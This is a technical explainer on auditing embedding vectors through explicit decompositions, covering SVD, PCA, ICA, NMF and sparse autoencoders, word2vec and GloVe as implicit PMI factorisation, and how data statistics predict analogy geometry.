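# What Learned Embeddings Encode: Auditing Vector Representations by Explicit Decomposition

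## Embeddings, decompositions and what an audit can ask

An embedding is a vector of real numbers that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, a text, an image or a user. Search engines and recommender systems use embeddings because a computer can compare two vectors much faster than two documents or two purchase histories. The model learns these numbers in training, and a person cannot tell what it has recorded by reading them. Opitz, Moeller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, note that classification, clustering and semantic search rely on text embeddings, but that these embeddings are still difficult to interpret.

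An audit of embeddings examines what information the vectors hold, in what form, and whether it affects the model's output. For example, a company might want to know whether its user vectors hold people's sex or income, even though nobody entered either into the system. Some audits use explicit decomposition, in which the auditor writes the embeddings as a sum or product of parts and inspects each part.

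### Words, texts, images and users

The best-known word embeddings come from the skip-gram model, which learns vectors that are good at predicting nearby words (*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, 2013). Adding and subtracting these vectors sometimes gives results that match the words' meanings. For example, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that King minus Man plus Woman is closest to the vector for Queen.

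A text embedding represents a whole sentence or document as a single vector. A search engine can embed the query "how do I descale a kettle" and return the documents with the nearest vectors, even if they share no words with it. For images, the standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures by contrastive learning, which raises the similarity between a picture's vector and the vector of its own caption and lowers its similarity to the vectors of other captions. The vector for a photograph of a dog therefore ends up near the vector for the phrase "a photo of a dog".

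User embeddings summarise behaviour. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues trained recommenders on a million film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and obtained a vector of 256 numbers for each of 6,040 users (*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, 2026). *SocRipple* (2025) describes a video recommender with one network for users and another for videos. The recommender scores a user and a video by the inner product of their vectors, s(u, i) = eᵤ · eᵢ, and training on past likes raises the scores of videos the user engaged with. Such systems can be very large. *TokenMinds* (2026) reports that a dense user embedding at YouTube takes up 4,608 bytes and that the serving system handles 1.44 million read requests per second.

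The internal states of a language model also count as embeddings. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

### Why single coordinates usually mean nothing

Stack the embeddings of n items, each with d numbers, as the rows of a matrix X. The matrix of their inner products is

G = XXᵀ, with Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.

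G determines every length, angle and distance among the items. Rotating the whole cloud of points replaces X by XQ, for some matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. This changes the coordinates but leaves the inner products the same, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The rest of the network can also compensate for the rotation. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves this for models that multiply an embedding u by a weight vector w, since rotating both leaves the prediction w · u unchanged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows the same for two linear layers. Since W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any rotation O, what a single coordinate of the middle vector represents can change without affecting the output. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks pack many features into few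 dimensions, rejects analyzing single coordinates in word embeddings and looks instead for directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

When training compares two different kinds of item, it does not determine even G. In a recommender that learns only from user–video scores, multiplying all user vectors by an invertible matrix and all video vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged but can change the inner products between users. Papageorgiou notes this freedom in its general form. *SocRipple* finds similar users by how close their vectors are, which a loss on user–video scores does not by itself determine.

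Studies of text embeddings also suggest that information is spread over many coordinates. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that deleting up to half of the coordinates at random only slightly reduces performance in retrieval and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cut the vectors of two models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, to 8 numbers, 0.2% of their original length, with hardly any loss in classification. E5-large was less redundant, losing about 13 points of performance when its vectors were cut to 128 numbers.

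Coordinates can matter, however, when an operation acts on each one separately, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the vector before such a step changes the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the term "privileged basis" for such cases, and lists word embeddings and the residual stream as cases without one.

This now looks slightly too strong for the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared the coordinates of one language model with those of 12 others. They paired each coordinate with its most correlated counterpart on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation of the pairs on different sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 comparisons.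 In a separate series of models, the gap was near zero before training and grew during training. One possible source is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. The best rotation the team could find still did far better than the original coordinates. So the coordinates of language models carry some meaning, but reading them one at a time would be a poor way to audit a model.

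### Five decompositions

Five standard methods write an embedding as a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ,

or, for all items at once, X ≈ CD, where the rows of D are the directions and C holds the weights. A property of the input that a method assigns to one direction, or to a small group of them, is a feature. The equation alone has endless solutions, because (CM)(M⁻¹D) = CD for any invertible M. Each method adds a condition in order to pick one, and that condition is an assumption about the embeddings.

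Singular value decomposition (SVD) requires orthogonal directions in order of strength:

X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U and of V are orthogonal and have length one, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Keeping the terms with the r largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation in squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem), and the error equals the sum of the discarded squares, σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …. Rotating X changes V but not U or Σ, so the weights UΣ do not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. SVD can also produce embeddings, for example from a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent.

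Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD after subtracting the mean embedding x̄ from every row. The directions then come in order of variance. Explained variance is the share of the total that a decomposition reproduces:

1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of xᵢ. For the first r principal components it equals (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). An auditor who reads PCA directions as features assumes that whatever matters varies a lot and that separate features lie at right angles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, doubt both for neural networks: much of the interesting information depends on context, and features overlap.

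Independent component analysis (ICA) trades orthogonality for statistical independence. It models the centred data as

X = SA,

where the columns of S are sources that vary independently of each other and A mixes them. If the data really arose in this way, with as many sources as dimensions and at most one Gaussian source, ICA recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale. The Gaussian condition has a simple reason: a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every side, so nothing marks its original axes. For embeddings the limit on the number of sources may be the more awkward one, since a model may well hold more features than dimensions.

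Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires that parts add up and never cancel:

X ≈ CD, with C ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

This suits counts, such as purchases. The solution is also unique when every feature has at least one nearly pure example. But embeddings contain negative numbers, so analysts either shift the data first or keep only the condition on C, a variant called semi-NMF. Shifting has a subtle drawback, because the condition D ≥ 0 depends on the coordinates, which are arbitrary.

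A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows more directions than dimensions and asks that each item use only a few of them. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, with ‖dⱼ‖ = 1.

Training minimises the average over all items of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other term, with strength λ, penalizes every active entry. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights z and lengthening the directions to match. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the weights of the directions it finds. If an item consists of a single direction with true weight c, the loss is lowest at z = c − λ/2. Some newer variants avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries and dropping the penalty. For the 256-dimensional MovieLens vectors, Kozaczuk and colleagues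 used 1,024 directions, with about 80 active per user.

Kozaczuk and colleagues base their case for sparsity on shopping habits. If a user's vector is the average of the vectors of the things the user bought, and each user mixes a few habits in proportions wₖ, then the expected user vector is Σₖ wₖdₖ, where dₖ is the average vector of purchases under habit k. These directions need not be orthogonal, since a "coffee connoisseur" and a "home barista" buy many of the same things. The formula is exact in expectation for averages, but they offer it only as a plausibility argument for transformers.

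### Recoverable, separate, used

Suppose a decomposition of user vectors yields a direction that an analyst labels "gardener". The label could imply three different claims: that one can recover from the vector whether someone gardens, that gardening has its own direction, and that the recommender uses it.

Recoverability is the weakest claim, and without a restriction on the means of recovery it is almost empty. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models send different inputs to different internal representations, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the hidden activations. Anything one could work out from the text is then recoverable from those activations in principle. A useful audit therefore states which readers it allows. The usual choice is a linear probe,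 a linear classifier or regression

ŷ = g(w · x + b),

whose weights the analyst fits to examples with known labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its limits. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) the distinction is formal: a representation encodes a property if the two share any information at all, while decodability requires a reader from a stated family whose expected error stays below a stated tolerance.

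To say that a property has its own direction is to make a claim about the form in which the embedding encodes it. *Use and usability* (2026), on what "representation" means across several sciences, treats linear decodability as one kind of usable format, in which later processing can exploit the information. A successful probe does not quite show that the property has its own direction, because the probe's direction may predict the property through something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech.

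Whether information is used depends on the model as well as the vector. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes two criteria from Harding (2023), that the activations must bear information about the property and that the system must use that information in its task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise. Language models show the same gap between what can be decoded and what is used. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined how models predict sequences from a hidden random process. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe recovered the ideal predictor's estimate of the hidden state with high accuracy, yet interventions on that estimate failed, even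 when they replaced the entire residual vector.

### A worked example

A model might give each item the embedding (3a, b), where a and b are independent factors, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two coordinates have variances 9 and 1, so PCA assigns 90% of the variance to a and 10% to b. A linear probe recovers both factors without error, because the signs of the coordinates are a and b. An analyst who kept only the first principal component would report 90% explained variance but lose all information about b.

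Rotating every vector by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to (3a − b)/√2 and (3a + b)/√2, each with variance 5. All inner products stay the same. For example, the items with (a, b) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) still have the inner product 9 − 1 = 8. But no threshold on a single coordinate now gets b right for more than three of the four combinations of a and b. A probe on both coordinates still recovers b perfectly from their difference.

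| Method | Parts for (3a, b) | Parts after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | a with 90% of the variance, b with 10% | the same |
| ICA | a and b | the same |
| NMF after shifting each coordinate to start at zero | a and b | the mixtures 3a − b and 3a + b |
| SAE with four directions, at its lowest loss | the four combinations of a and b | the same |

PCA succeeds here because the two factors have different variances. If the embedding were (a, b), the variances would be equal and PCA would fit every pair of orthogonal directions equally well. Only ICA's assumption of independence would still single out the factors. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parts uniquely.

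An SAE's sparse description need not use the underlying factors, because the sparsity penalty can favour directions that represent combinations of them. The SAE's weights cannot be negative, so a dictionary of factors needs four directions, one each for a = 1, a = −1, b = 1 and b = −1. Every item then uses two of them, with weights 3 and 1, and the penalty is 4λ. A dictionary with one direction for each combination reconstructs the items just as well using a single weight of √10, which lowers the penalty to about 3.16λ. Kozaczuk and colleagues describe a related effect, in which the penalty can favour finer directions that are each active for a different subset of users.

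The example also shows that the three audit questions can have different answers. A simple rule recovers the product ab, which indicates whether a and b agree, but ab has no direction because the best straight line gets only three of the four combinations right. For the question of use, let the model's output be w · x. With w = (1, 0), the output does not depend on b, however well a probe can recover it. With w = (0, 1), the output is b, so it depends only on the component with 10% of the variance. The vectors are identical in both cases, so no decomposition of the vectors alone could distinguish the two cases.

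### Kinds of evidence

A derivation starts from the training objective and proves what form the embeddings must take. It is the strongest evidence available, but only for models that satisfy its assumptions. A prediction can fail more easily, because researchers calculate the geometry from statistics of the data before comparing it with trained vectors. Agreement supports the account of where the geometry comes from, but does not show whether the model uses that geometry.

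Most published work is observational, meaning that researchers decompose the embeddings of a working model and describe the parts. This can establish that a nameable pattern exists, but not that it is the only or the best description. Repeating the analysis with new random seeds, data or settings rules out accidents but not a bias of the method. PCA, for example, returns orthogonal directions whatever the data.

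In a controlled test, the researcher either plants known factors and checks whether the method finds them, or compares the method's score with that of a random baseline, which is a decomposition or network with some parts left random. Such tests measure how well the method works but do not show that real embeddings have the planted structure, so Kozaczuk and colleagues consider their synthetic shoppers and their real datasets separately.

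Removal bears most directly on use. The researcher deletes a direction w from every vector,

x̃ = x − (x · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and watches the output. If performance falls, the deleted component probably contributed, provided that the deletion did not damage other information along the way. If nothing happens, the model may still use the property, because, as Barez and colleagues caution, a redundant copy elsewhere can preserve the behaviour.

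## Theory: the matrix that word-vector training factorises

Skip-gram training processes a text one pair of neighbouring words at a time, adjusting their vectors without ever building a table of word statistics. But its objective depends on the text only through such a table, and under one strong assumption the inner products of the trained vectors equal the table's entries. For this family of models, an auditor can therefore derive a decomposition from the training objective rather than having to choose one afterwards.

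### From the loss to PMI

The usual way to train skip-gram is negative sampling, the method in the software package word2vec. Each word has a vector w, and each context, meaning a word that occurs within a few positions of it, has a separate vector c. For every word–context pair in the text, the algorithm draws k more contexts at random. These are the negative samples, and the training task is to tell real pairs from random ones. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

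σ(w · c), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Let n(w, c) be the number of times a pair occurs, n(w) and n(c) the totals for the word and the context, and N the number of all pairs. The algorithm draws k·n(w) negative samples for the word w, and each of them is c with probability n(c)/N. So the pair turns up n = n(w, c) times as a real pair and, on average, m = k·n(w)n(c)/N times as a negative one. Its total loss is

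L(x) = −n log σ(x) − m log σ(−x), where x = w · c.

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), which gives

L′(x) = −n σ(−x) + m σ(x).

At the minimum this is zero, so σ(x)/σ(−x) = n/m. The left side equals eˣ, and therefore

x = log(n/m) = log[n(w, c)·N / (n(w)·n(c))] − log k.

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the pair,

PMI(w, c) = log[P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))].

It is 0 for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and log 2 for words that do so twice as often. The result is

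w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Levy and Goldberg derived this formula in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). The second derivative of L, (n + m)σ(x)σ(−x), is always positive, so L has only one minimum for each pair. If the rows of W are the word vectors and the rows of C the context vectors, training factorises the table of PMI values, shifted down by log k, into the product WCᵀ. In practice, word2vec draws negative samples in proportion to n(c)^¾ rather than n(c), which changes only P(c) in the formula.

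### What replaces the formula for short vectors

The derivation minimises the loss of each pair separately. This is valid only if training can change one inner product without changing the others, which requires vectors with a great many dimensions. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions.

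Most word pairs in a large vocabulary never occur, and these pairs cause a separate problem. With n = 0 the loss is −m log σ(−x), which keeps falling as x goes to minus infinity, so no finite vectors reach the minimum.

Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, give a description that holds at any dimension. Write p = n/(n + m) for the share of a pair's appearances that are real. The loss then becomes

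L(x) = (n + m)[log(1 + eˣ) − px].

This is the loss of a logistic regression on n + m trials, of which a share p succeed. Summed over all pairs, with x = w · c, it is a weighted logistic version of PCA. The log odds of p are log(n/m), so the optimal x in every cell is still PMI − log k. But vectors with few dimensions cannot reach this value in every cell, and the weights determine how the error is distributed across cells. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) also derives an explicit factorisation without assuming a large dimension.

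A plain SVD of the PMI table distributes the errors differently, because it counts a squared error the same in every cell. Close to its minimum x*, the skip-gram loss grows as

½ · nm/(n + m) · (x − x*)².

The factor nm/(n + m) is smaller than n, so a pair that occurs once has a weight below 1. A pair with n = m = 1,000 has a weight of 500.

Levy and Goldberg compared SVD with trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Since SVD cannot handle infinite entries, they set all negative cells of the shifted table to zero, producing a table known as positive PMI. With 1,000 dimensions and k = 1, SVD missed the optimal value of the skip-gram objective by 24.2% and trained skip-gram missed it by 7.4%. With k = 15, the gaps were 265% and 6.0%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that SVD drifts towards an all-zero solution as the shift turns more cells to zero. They also report that the positive table,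 before SVD, comes within 0.0001% of the optimum. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, because replacing minus infinity with zero adds log 2 to the loss for every negative sample of an unseen pair, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The tests on language tasks do not depend on this calculation. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", skip-gram got up to 62.7% right and SVD at most 44.8%. The two did about equally well on ratings of word similarity. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that skip-gram's weights explain the gap on analogies, because grammatical analogies rely on very common context words such as "the" and "many".

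Even a perfect fit to the table would not determine the word vectors, because they have the same freedom as the user and video vectors of a recommender. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) notes that the solution therefore depends on the starting values and the length of training. In an SVD, UΣVᵀ, the analyst must choose how to split Σ between words and contexts. Levy and Goldberg found that an even split, W = U√Σ and C = V√Σ, works much better than giving all of Σ to the words, but they had no theoretical reason for it.

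Gradient descent provides a possible reason for the even split. When the loss depends only on the products w · c, very small training steps leave the matrix WᵀW − CᵀC unchanged. If the vectors start near zero, WᵀW and CᵀC therefore stay almost equal, as they are in the even split. Real training takes larger, noisier steps, so the argument is only approximate.

### Four words and two contexts

A small example shows what the factorisation produces and how a training setting can alter it. Suppose a text contains these pairs:

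| | fur | road |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 3 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 3 |
| bus | 1 | 3 |

There are 16 pairs. Each word occurs 4 times and each context 8 times, so if words and contexts were independent, the expected count in every cell would be 4 × 8/16 = 2. The PMI of cat and fur is log(3/2) = 0.405, and that of cat and road is log(1/2) = −0.693. Dog has the same values as cat, and for car and bus the two values are swapped.

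The SVD of this PMI table has two directions. One gives cat and dog the weight ½ and car and bus −½, which separates animals from vehicles. The other gives all four words the weight ½ and describes what they have in common, here a slightly negative average. With a = 0.405 and b = −0.693, the singular values are

√2·|a − b| = 1.554 for animal against vehicle,
√2·|a + b| = 0.407 for the common offset.

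With k = 5, every cell falls by log 5 = 1.609, to −1.204 or −2.303. The difference between the two values doesn't change, so its singular value stays at 1.554. The offset's singular value rises to 4.96, which makes the offset the leading direction. From the same text, an analyst who looked only at the first component would find "animal or vehicle" with k = 1 and a number shared by all four words with k = 5.

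This reversal also occurs in skip-gram when it has only one dimension to describe the four words. With k = 1, a solution that separates animals from vehicles has a total loss of 21.2, compared with 22.2 for one that gives every word the same vector. With k = 5, the separating solution has a loss of 66.2 and the uniform one 43.3.

*A Statistical Inference Framework* points out that the number of negative samples, k, also changes the weights. In the example, the factor nm/(n + m) is 1.8 times as large for cat and fur as for cat and road when k = 1, and 2.5 times when k = 5.

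PCA helps somewhat here, because subtracting the mean removes anything the words have in common. If the vectors have two dimensions, PCA finds the distinction between animals and vehicles for any k. It cannot recover that distinction from the uniform one-dimensional solution, because training did not encode it.

### The same table in GloVe and DeepWalk

Other shallow models factorise close relatives of the PMI table. The best known is GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, designed to work from the table of counts directly. They start from ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish ice from steam, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. They therefore want the difference between two word vectors to encode the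 ratio:

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · cₖ = log(Pᵢₖ/Pⱼₖ),

where Pᵢₖ is the probability of context k given word i. One solution is wᵢ · cₖ = log Pᵢₖ = log Xᵢₖ − log Xᵢ, where Xᵢₖ is the number of times the two occur together and Xᵢ the total for word i. Pennington and colleagues replace log Xᵢ by a learned constant bᵢ and add a similar constant for the context:

wᵢ · cₖ + bᵢ + b̃ₖ = log Xᵢₖ.

Training minimises the weighted squared error of this equation, where each pair's weight is (X/100)^¾, capped at 1. Pairs that never occur together have weight zero, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. These pairs make up 75–95% of the table, depending on the size of the vocabulary.

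If the learned constants equal log Xᵢ and log Xₖ, the inner product is PMI minus the logarithm of the total count. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (Qi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that calls GloVe almost equivalent to factorising this shifted table. The equivalence is loose because training does not force the constants to take these values. They can also absorb a common offset. In the four-word example, the log counts are log 3 and 0. GloVe can set the constants to sum to ½ log 3 in every cell, and a single dimension with products of ±½ log 3 then fits the table exactly.

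Landgraf and Bellay point out that GloVe also differs from skip-gram in how it treats rare pairs. Suppose two very common words occur together only once, and so do two rare words. GloVe gives both pairs the same weight and the same target, apart from the constants. For skip-gram, the common words' single co-occurrence is strong evidence that they tend not to appear together, since chance alone would have produced many more.

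DeepWalk applies skip-gram to networks, such as friendships on a social site. It takes random walks along the links and treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. Yang and Liu (2015), in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization*, analysed it with a softmax in place of negative sampling. The inner product for nodes i and j is then, up to a constant for each node, the logarithm of the average probability that a walk from i is at j after 1, 2, …, t steps. Yang and Liu, too, assume that every inner product can vary freely.

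For negative sampling, Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, obtained the corresponding formula. Let Pʳ(i, j) be the probability of going from i to j in exactly r steps, dⱼ the number of links at j, vol the sum of all these numbers, and T the window size. Then DeepWalk factorises the table with entries

log[(vol/dⱼ) · (1/T) Σᵣ₌₁ᵀ Pʳ(i, j)] − log k.

This formula is also a PMI. It compares the chance of finding the walk at j shortly after i with the chance of finding it at j at a random moment, which is dⱼ/vol for a very long walk. With T = 1 and k = 1, a link between nodes i and j has the value log(vol/(dᵢdⱼ)). In a network of 50 links, vol is 100, so a link between two nodes with 2 links each has the value log 25 = 3.2, while a link from one of them to a hub with 25 links has the value log 2 = 0.7.

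The derivation assumes infinitely long walks on an undirected, connected network whose nodes cannot be split into two groups with links only between them. Qiu and colleagues also built the table explicitly, approximating it for large windows, and factorised it with SVD. On four networks, this improved on DeepWalk and on LINE, the method with T = 1, by up to 50% in relative terms. A gain that large means the SVD does not simply reproduce DeepWalk's vectors, even though both methods start from the same table.

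### Learning one direction at a time

The PMI formula identifies the table but not the low-rank approximation that training finds. Weighted factorisation has no general closed solution, and finding the best one is NP-hard. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, get around this by solving a slightly different problem exactly. They approximate the loss for small x, using

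log(1 + eˣ) ≈ log 2 + x/2 + x²/8.

For a pair with n real and m negative appearances, the loss becomes

L(x) ≈ (n + m)/8 · (x − M)² + constant, with M = 2(n − m)/(n + m).

So the new target is M, the difference between observed and expected counts divided by their average. In the four-word example with k = 1, M is 0.4 for cat and fur and −0.667 for cat and road, close to the PMI values of 0.405 and −0.693. In general, for k = 1,

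PMI = M + M³/12 + M⁵/80 + ….

M and PMI diverge for strong associations because M always lies between −2 and 2. For words that occur together 10 times as often as chance predicts, M is 1.64 and PMI is 2.30; at 100 times, the values are 1.96 and 4.61. The lower bound gives a pair that never occurs a target of −2 instead of minus infinity, so rare and absent pairs no longer dominate a least-squares fit.

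Karkada and colleagues make two more changes. They use the same vectors for words and contexts, so that the matrix of products is WWᵀ. They also reweight the pairs so that n + m is the same for all of them. word2vec does something similar when it skips many occurrences of very frequent words. With equal weights, the total loss is proportional to the plain squared error

‖WWᵀ − M‖²,

and the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the best solution for vectors with d dimensions:

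W = V√Λ Q.

Here Λ holds the d largest eigenvalues of M, V holds the matching eigenvectors, and Q is any rotation. These eigenvalues must be non-negative because WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, M had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than the 200 dimensions the team used.

SVD gives an exact solution when all weights are equal, and also when each weight is the product of a row number and a column number, because the analyst can rescale the table first. Correspondence analysis, an older statistical method for tables of counts, relies on this second case. Qi and colleagues show that it factorises P(w, c)/(P(w)P(c)) − 1, with weights P(w)P(c). When a pair co-occurs about as often as expected by chance, this quantity is nearly equal to the pair's PMI.

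The theory of Karkada and colleagues also describes the course of training. Suppose the vectors start out small and training proceeds in very small steps. The model then learns the eigenvectors of M in order of their eigenvalues, strongest first. The strength of each direction follows an S-shaped curve, from its small initial value s² up to the eigenvalue λ:

s²(t) = s² / [e^(−λt) + (s²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))].

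It gets about halfway at the time

τ = (1/λ) log(λ/s²).

With s² = 0.0001, a direction with λ = 10 reaches this point at t = 1.2, one with λ = 5 at t = 2.2 and one with λ = 1 at t = 9.2. The first is almost fully learned before the last has visibly begun to grow. Stopping early is much like using vectors with fewer dimensions, because both leave out the weaker directions. The proof is complete for initial vectors that already line up with the eigenvectors. For small random initial vectors, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they expect to be rigorous but have not proved to be so.

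### How well the solution matches trained word2vec

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words and 200-dimensional vectors. They compared word2vec with vectors trained on the approximate loss and with three direct factorisations. The analogy scores are percentages of correct answers; the similarity scores are rank correlations with human ratings of word pairs in the MEN dataset.

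| Vectors | Analogies | Similarity (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Trained on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| SVD of M | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The SVD of M requires no training and comes within 2 points of word2vec on analogies. On similarity, it scores about the same as positive PMI, which agrees with Levy and Goldberg's earlier results. Similar scores do not prove that two sets of vectors have the same structure, so the team also compared their principal components. In both word2vec and the approximate model, the words nearest to the first component are personal names, and the next two components concern government and geography. word2vec's eleventh component, about combat, matches the approximate model's tenth. Positive PMI matches word2vec less closely and puts government third. By the hundredth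 component, the nearest words no longer suggest a topic in either word2vec or the approximate model.

The components that people can name are thus mostly the broad topics of Wikipedia. An auditor should not expect to find a relation such as verb tense in a single principal component. Karkada and colleagues took the difference vectors between pairs such as "went" and "going" and found that a handful of strong eigenvectors account for most of what the differences have in common. The rest looks like random noise. As the number of dimensions grows, the common part first stands out more clearly from the noise and then less so. Analogy scores can stay high even then, because the other words also move further apart and are less likely to be mistaken for the right answer.

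The team tested each of their changes to word2vec separately. The approximate loss hardly altered how the strengths of the directions grew. The equal weights caused the directions to be learned neatly one at a time, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly during training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a stronger effect in a simplified model that predicts the next word, which learned all directions at the same time when trained with a suitably weighted square loss. The order of learning therefore depends on the weights as well as the text.

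The close match also depends on k. In the main comparison, Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec with k = 1, so the log k shift was zero. For larger k, sharing vectors limits what the model can fit. The entries of WWᵀ add up to the squared length of the sum of all word vectors, which cannot be negative. A model with shared vectors therefore cannot reproduce a large negative offset like the one in the four-word example with k = 5. Ordinary word2vec can, because its word and context vectors can point in opposite directions. The theory also remains untested on GloVe.

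## Prediction: deriving the geometry of embeddings from data statistics

If training factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics, it should be possible to calculate from the table how a group of words will be arranged in the embedding. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 attempt this. Each assumes a simple pattern in the statistics, derives the eigenvectors from it, and looks for the resulting shape in embeddings.

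In all three papers, the word vectors come from an eigendecomposition of the table, not from running word2vec. Comparing predictions with these vectors therefore tests whether real text has the assumed pattern. The evidence that training factorises the table still comes from earlier comparisons with trained word2vec. Language models provide a more independent test, because nobody built their vectors from a table.

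### Analogies from binary attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) try to explain four observations about analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. PMI is log R(i, j), where R(i, j) = P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)).

- The leading eigenvectors of R already contain the analogy structure.
- Analogies become more accurate as the embedding keeps more eigenvectors, and then level off.
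- Vectors made from log R do better than vectors made from R.
- Analogies survive even if all the word pairs that illustrate the relation, such as king–queen and man–woman, are missing from the corpus. Chiang and colleagues reported this in 2020.

In the model, a word is nothing more than a list of d attributes, each +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Every combination of attributes is a word, so there are 2ᵈ words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common,

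R(i, j) = (1 + s₁aᵢ₁aⱼ₁)(1 + s₂aᵢ₂aⱼ₂) … (1 + s_d aᵢ_d aⱼ_d).

Here aᵢₖ is attribute k of word i, and sₖ is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. Attribute k multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by 1 + sₖ if they share it and by 1 − sₖ if they differ in it.

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Since aᵢₖaⱼₖ can only be 1 or −1,

log(1 + sₖaᵢₖaⱼₖ) = αₖ + βₖaᵢₖaⱼₖ, with βₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)].

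Apart from a constant, PMI is therefore the inner product of vectors with coordinates √βₖ aᵢₖ. Each attribute has its own direction, and changing an attribute moves every word by the same amount. King − man + woman then equals queen exactly, whatever the strengths.

Without the logarithm, extra directions appear that stand for products of attributes. Take four words with a royalty attribute r of strength 0.8 and a gender attribute g of strength 0.6, where r = 1 for king and queen and g = 1 for woman and queen. The eigenvalues of R are 4, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.92, and each word has the coordinates

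(1, 0.89r, 0.77g, 0.69rg).

With two dimensions, king and queen have the same vector. With three, king − man + woman equals queen exactly. Adding a fourth breaks the analogy. The fourth coordinate of king − man + woman is −2.08, while queen's is 0.69, so the result is closer to king (distance 2.1) than to queen (2.8). When there are many attributes of very different strengths, the product of two strong attributes can outrank a single weak attribute, so some directions that harm analogies enter the embedding before all the useful ones do.

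Korchinski and colleagues tested the model on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. They counted an analogy as correct if the nearest word was the right one. As predicted, log R did better than R, and its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions. They had to add 0.01 to R before taking the logarithm, because real tables have empty cells and the model's table has none. They also found that the leading eigenvalues of Wikipedia's PMI table vary widely. This is evidence against an older explanation in which word meanings spread evenly in all directions, which would make those eigenvalues equal.

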